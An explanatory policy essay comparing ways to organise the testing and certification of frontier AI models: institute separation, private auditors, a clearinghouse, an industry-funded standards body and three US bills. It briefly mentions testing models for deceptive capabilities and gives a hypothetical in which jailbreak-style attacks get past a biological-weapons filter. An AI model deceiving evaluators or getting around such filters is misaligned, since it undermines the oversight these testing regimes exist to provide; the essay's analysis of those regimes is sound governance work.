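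The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told MPs in July that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced models. A Commons committee published a similar warning the next day. British legislation could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But if the US government had forbidden the model's export, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market, and UK AISI would have nothing to test.

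## Ways to arrange building, testing and certifying

A government can decide who pays its testers, who appoints them, who gives them access to models and who publishes their results, though it can't shield them from every outside pressure. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed five main arrangements, and each leaves at least one conflict of interest.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who grants access | Who publishes | Conflict that remains |
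|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off unit inside one body | The body that also builds | Its director | The director for the body's own models, companies for theirs | The director | Testers and builders share a boss |
| Separate bodies under one ministry | The ministry | The minister | Companies, unless a law compels them | The testing body, if the minister lets it | The minister wants the national model or industry to do well |
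| Statutory agency | The legislature | Usually the government | Companies, under legal compulsion | The agency, under rules in its statute | Politicians can press or replace its head |
| Private evaluators under public supervision | Companies, directly or through a fund | The company or a public body | Companies, by contract or legal duty | The evaluator, within its contract or licence | Evaluators hope for more work |
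| Industry-funded standards body | Companies | A board of public and industry members | Companies, at first by choice | The body | Companies influence the standards they must meet |

These are typical answers, and a well-written law can change several of them, for example by requiring a ministry's testers to publish every result by a fixed date.

### Keeping the testers in government

The cheapest arrangement is to separate testers from builders within the same organisation. An organisation like ETRI, which hosts South Korea's institute, could give its testers a separate manager and locked files within weeks. Locking the files would protect outside companies' secrets fairly well. But the director who set up this separation could also end it, and would still have to defend the organisation's own model in public.

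Moving the testers to a separate body under the same ministry leaves the minister with the conflict of interest, because the minister oversees both the builders and the testers. The separation helps a good deal if the minister doesn't favour a particular model, but not much if the minister has already announced a launch date for one. The obvious addition is to ban the minister from instructing the testers, as EU law does for air traffic supervisors.

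A statutory agency has duties that a minister can't rewrite alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues for a dedicated American body, and notes that lawmakers in both chambers of Congress have introduced bills to give the Commerce Department's existing testing centre a basis in law. Funding may matter as much as legal status. A draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre instead of $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

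Congress could also put such a body where its independence would be in doubt. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a set computing threshold to take part before selling a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would solve the problem of access, but the testers would work in a department whose own laboratories train models. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A Cabinet department would have high status but little independence, because the President can dismiss its secretary at any time.

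### Which tests need a public tester

Governments can run some tests themselves and leave others to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at who does the auditing in nine other fields to try to work out which tests a public body should run. Eight of the cases are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

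They split each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They rated each field low, medium or high on up to seven factors, using rough indicators such as auditors' salaries to estimate how specialised the skills were, and the length and state of international standards to estimate how uncertain the risks were. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, and accounting and radio devices 1.43.

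Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure for choosing an auditor. A government should first ask how critical a test is, and then who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to run it. For AI, they recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard benchmarks.

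Stein and colleagues also estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for this work. They scaled the staff of existing regulators to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. Aviation's 1,800 auditing staff became 600–900, and the 1,200 for medical devices became 100–200. But the 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250–2,000, which is 31 to 50 times as many. They call these first, rough approximations, which seems right. Even the lowest is far above the dozen or so people the American institute had after its first year.

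A bigger limitation is that the study recorded who does the auditing, not whether the auditing works. A rule drawn from existing practice will copy any mistakes in that practice. Its rating for AI was also very uncertain, ranging from 1.7 (below power grids) to 2.86 (above nuclear plants). The case for direct public testing depends on AI being near the top of that range. AI probably is near the top for help with biological weapons, but probably isn't for most benchmarks.

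Stein and colleagues also assumed that private companies would develop the models. Their procedure favours public testers for critical work because public testers have no stake in a company's product. A state that trains its own model loses that advantage, so it can't use the study to decide who should test that model.

### Who chooses the private auditor

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

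An auditor hired by the company it audits may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, as Gujarat's pollution auditors could before the experiment there. A good reputation offers some protection, because a company gains little from an auditor nobody believes. But that protection is weakest when outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, as is usually the case with AI models.

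The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. AI companies that opt in would still pay for their audits, but the clearinghouse would collect the fees, pay the auditors, and choose which auditor examines each company.

The proposal favors private auditors under federal oversight, partly on the grounds that *Trump v. Slaughter* and other recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies. This is a fair point, but the clearinghouse would have the same weakness, because a President who could replace its head could also influence which firms it accredited. That influence would be less direct, though, because the testers would work elsewhere and have other clients.

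The clearinghouse resembles the Gujarat system, with assigned auditors and a central fund, but the AI market has far fewer companies. Gujarat's experiment covered 473 plants, so no single plant mattered much to the fund or to an auditor. If six AI companies shared the clearinghouse's costs equally and one opted out, the fund would lose about 17% of its income. The largest companies would probably pay more than an equal share, so the fund would lose even more if one of them left. Even if the clearinghouse assigned work at random, auditors would repeatedly deal with the same few companies and would want to stay on good terms with them.

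Compulsory fees would fix the first problem. Drug companies have to pay the FDA's fees whether or not they like its decisions. Fixing the second problem would require someone to check the auditors. Engineering colleges did this in Gujarat by repeating a fifth of the readings. An AI institute could do it for a clearinghouse, and would be well suited to the job if it had no model of its own and had not advised the company.

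Private evaluators have also proposed rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. It cites a 2025 proposal from the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum conditions on access to models, pay tied to outcomes, and when an evaluator should step aside. These conditions would help and have few drawbacks, but an evaluator short of work might be tempted to waive them.

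### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

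OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

In both cases, the evaluators write the report and the company controls some of what the public can read. That is much better than a veto, but a redaction can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and an agreed scope can keep a subject out of the report. One remedy would be to let a public institute read the full version and say whether the redactions changed its meaning.

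Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR depends on an agreement with Anthropic, so it has some reason to preserve the relationship. People who share an office for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass one another, whoever employs them.

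In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at all of them. Such a law would remove a company's power to dismiss its monitors, but Congress would still have to decide who chooses them.

### A standards body that companies pay for

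Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the proposed process. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

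Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same pattern, developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement.

An industry-funded body could pay salaries that governments can't match, and its budget wouldn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. It would also have no model of its own to defend, so it would satisfy the separation argument as far as building goes. But the companies that build the models would fund it and might help govern it.

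Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public than industry governors on its board, but some people worry that public governors acquire conflicts over time and that the board's priorities shift. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that foreign governments would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

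FINRA has another advantage that an AI body would lack, which is that it oversees thousands of firms, many of them small, that compete in many different ways. A handful of frontier developers could agree much more easily on what they want left out of a standard.

Even a company that advertises its concern for safety has a stake in how strict the rules are, and companies' own proposals give some reason for worry. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it arguably made blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic had every right to propose a law, and other readers might judge the draft more kindly.

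A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wants to keep companies out of this role. In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September, it asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. This would deal with the companies' stake in the rules, but the government would need enough experts to write good ones.

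### Separating the standard, the tools and the tests

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work differently. Their plan gives three jobs to different organisations, with different sources of money:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for these.
- **Infrastructure** means shared testing tools. AI companies would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks.
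- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with national security expertise, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased models they use internally. A small group of cleared intelligence officials would share information about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give confidential findings to the company, and keep dangerous details classified.

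This plan reduces bias in the ground rules because an engineer who has spent a year on one kind of safeguard wouldn't be the person writing a standard that happens to suit it. It also directs industry money to where it does the least harm. A company that pays for shared testing software gains little influence over any one result, especially if the code is open.

The drawbacks are harder to judge. UK AISI writes tests, built Inspect and evaluates models, and each job helps with the others. Its testers know which tools they need because they use them every day. Splitting it into three bodies would lose some of these benefits for a modest gain, since UK AISI has no model of its own and its standards aren't binding. A split makes more sense for a body whose tests decide what companies may sell. Even then, somebody has to appoint the evaluators, and if companies fund the evaluations, the evaluators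 may still worry about losing that funding.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, which may change soon after the test. They want the body to say plainly that its early results are provisional. UK AISI is similarly cautious about its own tests.

### The three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by the first week of December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mostly in who does the testing and what happens as a result.

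| Bill | Who tests | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | It can block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | It sets binding standards and can block a release |

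**The FRONTIER Act** began in July as a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary, an Under Secretary would have licensed verification organisations under conflict-of-interest rules, and the GAO would have monitored whether there were enough of them. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that these organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

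Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favours competing verifiers because they can improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. But disasters are rare, so poor work may go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance each year of a disaster that exposes its carelessness. The verifier would have about a 90% chance of going five years without one. During that time, it might win clients from stricter verifiers if developers could choose. The conflict-of-interest rules would therefore need to cover how a developer gets its verifier, and the government would have to check verifiers' work without waiting for a disaster.

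**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent verifiers but requires government approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The verifiers' findings, and any bias in them, would then matter much more than if they only informed the public.

**The SAFE AI Act** comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that developers would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger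 rules. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it would do the most to solve the problem of access. It would also create the sharpest conflict of interest within the centre. In 2025 the centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and worked with OpenAI while the company fixed them. Under the Act, the centre's findings could determine whether such a product reached the market. If its staff also helped design the fixes, they would be judging their own work. Congress could avoid this fairly easily by letting the centre report weaknesses but not design safeguards for models it will test.

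The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts carry less of this risk, since private verifiers would do the testing. But all three bills would leave the final decision with the Commerce Department, which could be too lenient with a national champion or too harsh with a company the President disliked. A requirement to publish the evaluators' findings, and the reasons for any decision that departed from them, would make either bias easier to spot.

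Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose an international version of the same idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under their treaty, a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of models above a computing threshold. An institute has no stake in another country's chatbot unless its own government is backing a rival. But the institutes would become licensers, so they would have to stop providing much of the help they now give companies.

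### Matching what an institute builds to how people use its tests

The right arrangement depends on what an institute builds and what happens after its tests. The table below covers things the institute builds itself.

| What the institute builds | Tests used for research | Tests used for public warnings | Tests used for permission to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and tools | Acceptable: it has no model to favour | Acceptable: others can rerun open tests and dispute the warning | Acceptable with safeguards: outside bodies help set the pass mark and review any secret questions, because the institute may overlook what it can't test well |
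| Safeguards and advice for a company's model | Acceptable: no release depends on the result, and the researchers can disclose their part | Acceptable with safeguards: it discloses its help, and outsiders test the parts it worked on | Incompatible: the certificate would cover its own work |
| Research models | Acceptable: nobody sells them or relies on them | Acceptable with safeguards: it publishes its methods where this is safe and outsiders check them, because people looking for a danger may overstate it | Acceptable with safeguards: a written rule keeps the models out of use, and someone outside the research team decides on permission |
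| Models for public or commercial use | Acceptable with safeguards: it discloses its interest and gives every model the same test | Incompatible: it would be warning people about its competitors, and they could refuse it access | Incompatible: it would decide whether its own model and its competitors could be sold |

Some of these cells are debatable. The inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 lets a type C body inspect products like its own if it has safeguards, so one could argue that an institute with a chatbot should be free to warn the public about other companies' chatbots. But to do this well, the institute would need those companies' unreleased models, and most of the companies can refuse to share them. People do have good reason to believe the institute's warnings about its own chatbot, because it has nothing to gain by exaggerating.

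The cell on tests and permission assumes that the institute keeps some questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Secrecy helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Hiding part of each benchmark brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets, but its results are a reason to have someone outside the institute review the hidden questions.

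If the institute's host or ministry builds the model, the institute has less at stake than if it had built the model itself. It can reasonably publish warnings if it discloses the connection and an outside tester repeats its work on that model and its direct competitors. A body outside the ministry should decide whether to permit release.

### A safeguard in March and a certificate in June

Suppose an institute finds that a company's model gives useful answers to questions about biological weapons, and its testers help the company's engineers design a filter. Three months later, a new licensing law takes effect, and the government asks the institute to certify the model. The institute would then be deciding whether to permit the release of a model whose safeguard it helped design, and those two roles are incompatible.

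An institute that tests its own filter can get a misleading result even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose its testers collected 40 attacks in March and designed the filter with those in mind. In June the filter blocks 38 of the 40, or 95%, above the 90% the law requires. A second team that has never seen the filter tries 40 new attacks, and the filter blocks only 30, or 75%. The institute would have passed the model because it knows the March attacks best and so is likely to test for them and others like them.

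In June, the institute can still give the certifier its records from March, including the attacks it never managed to block, and confirm that particular flaws are gone. It could also test something unrelated to the filter, such as how well the model breaks into computer networks, and hand over the results as evidence. But another body should test the filter and sign the certificate, perhaps a foreign institute or a private evaluator assigned by a clearinghouse.

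If the institute had only described the attacks in March and left the engineers to design the filter, it could have certified the model in June, with outsiders helping to set the pass mark, because product certifiers may explain their findings. But the company might have ended up with a worse filter or waited longer for a good one. An institute that expects to certify a model therefore has to choose its role before it knows how much help the company will need.

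If no other qualified tester is available by June, the government can delay the release or allow a limited one without a certificate. A limited release carries some risk, but users would know that no independent tester had checked the filter.
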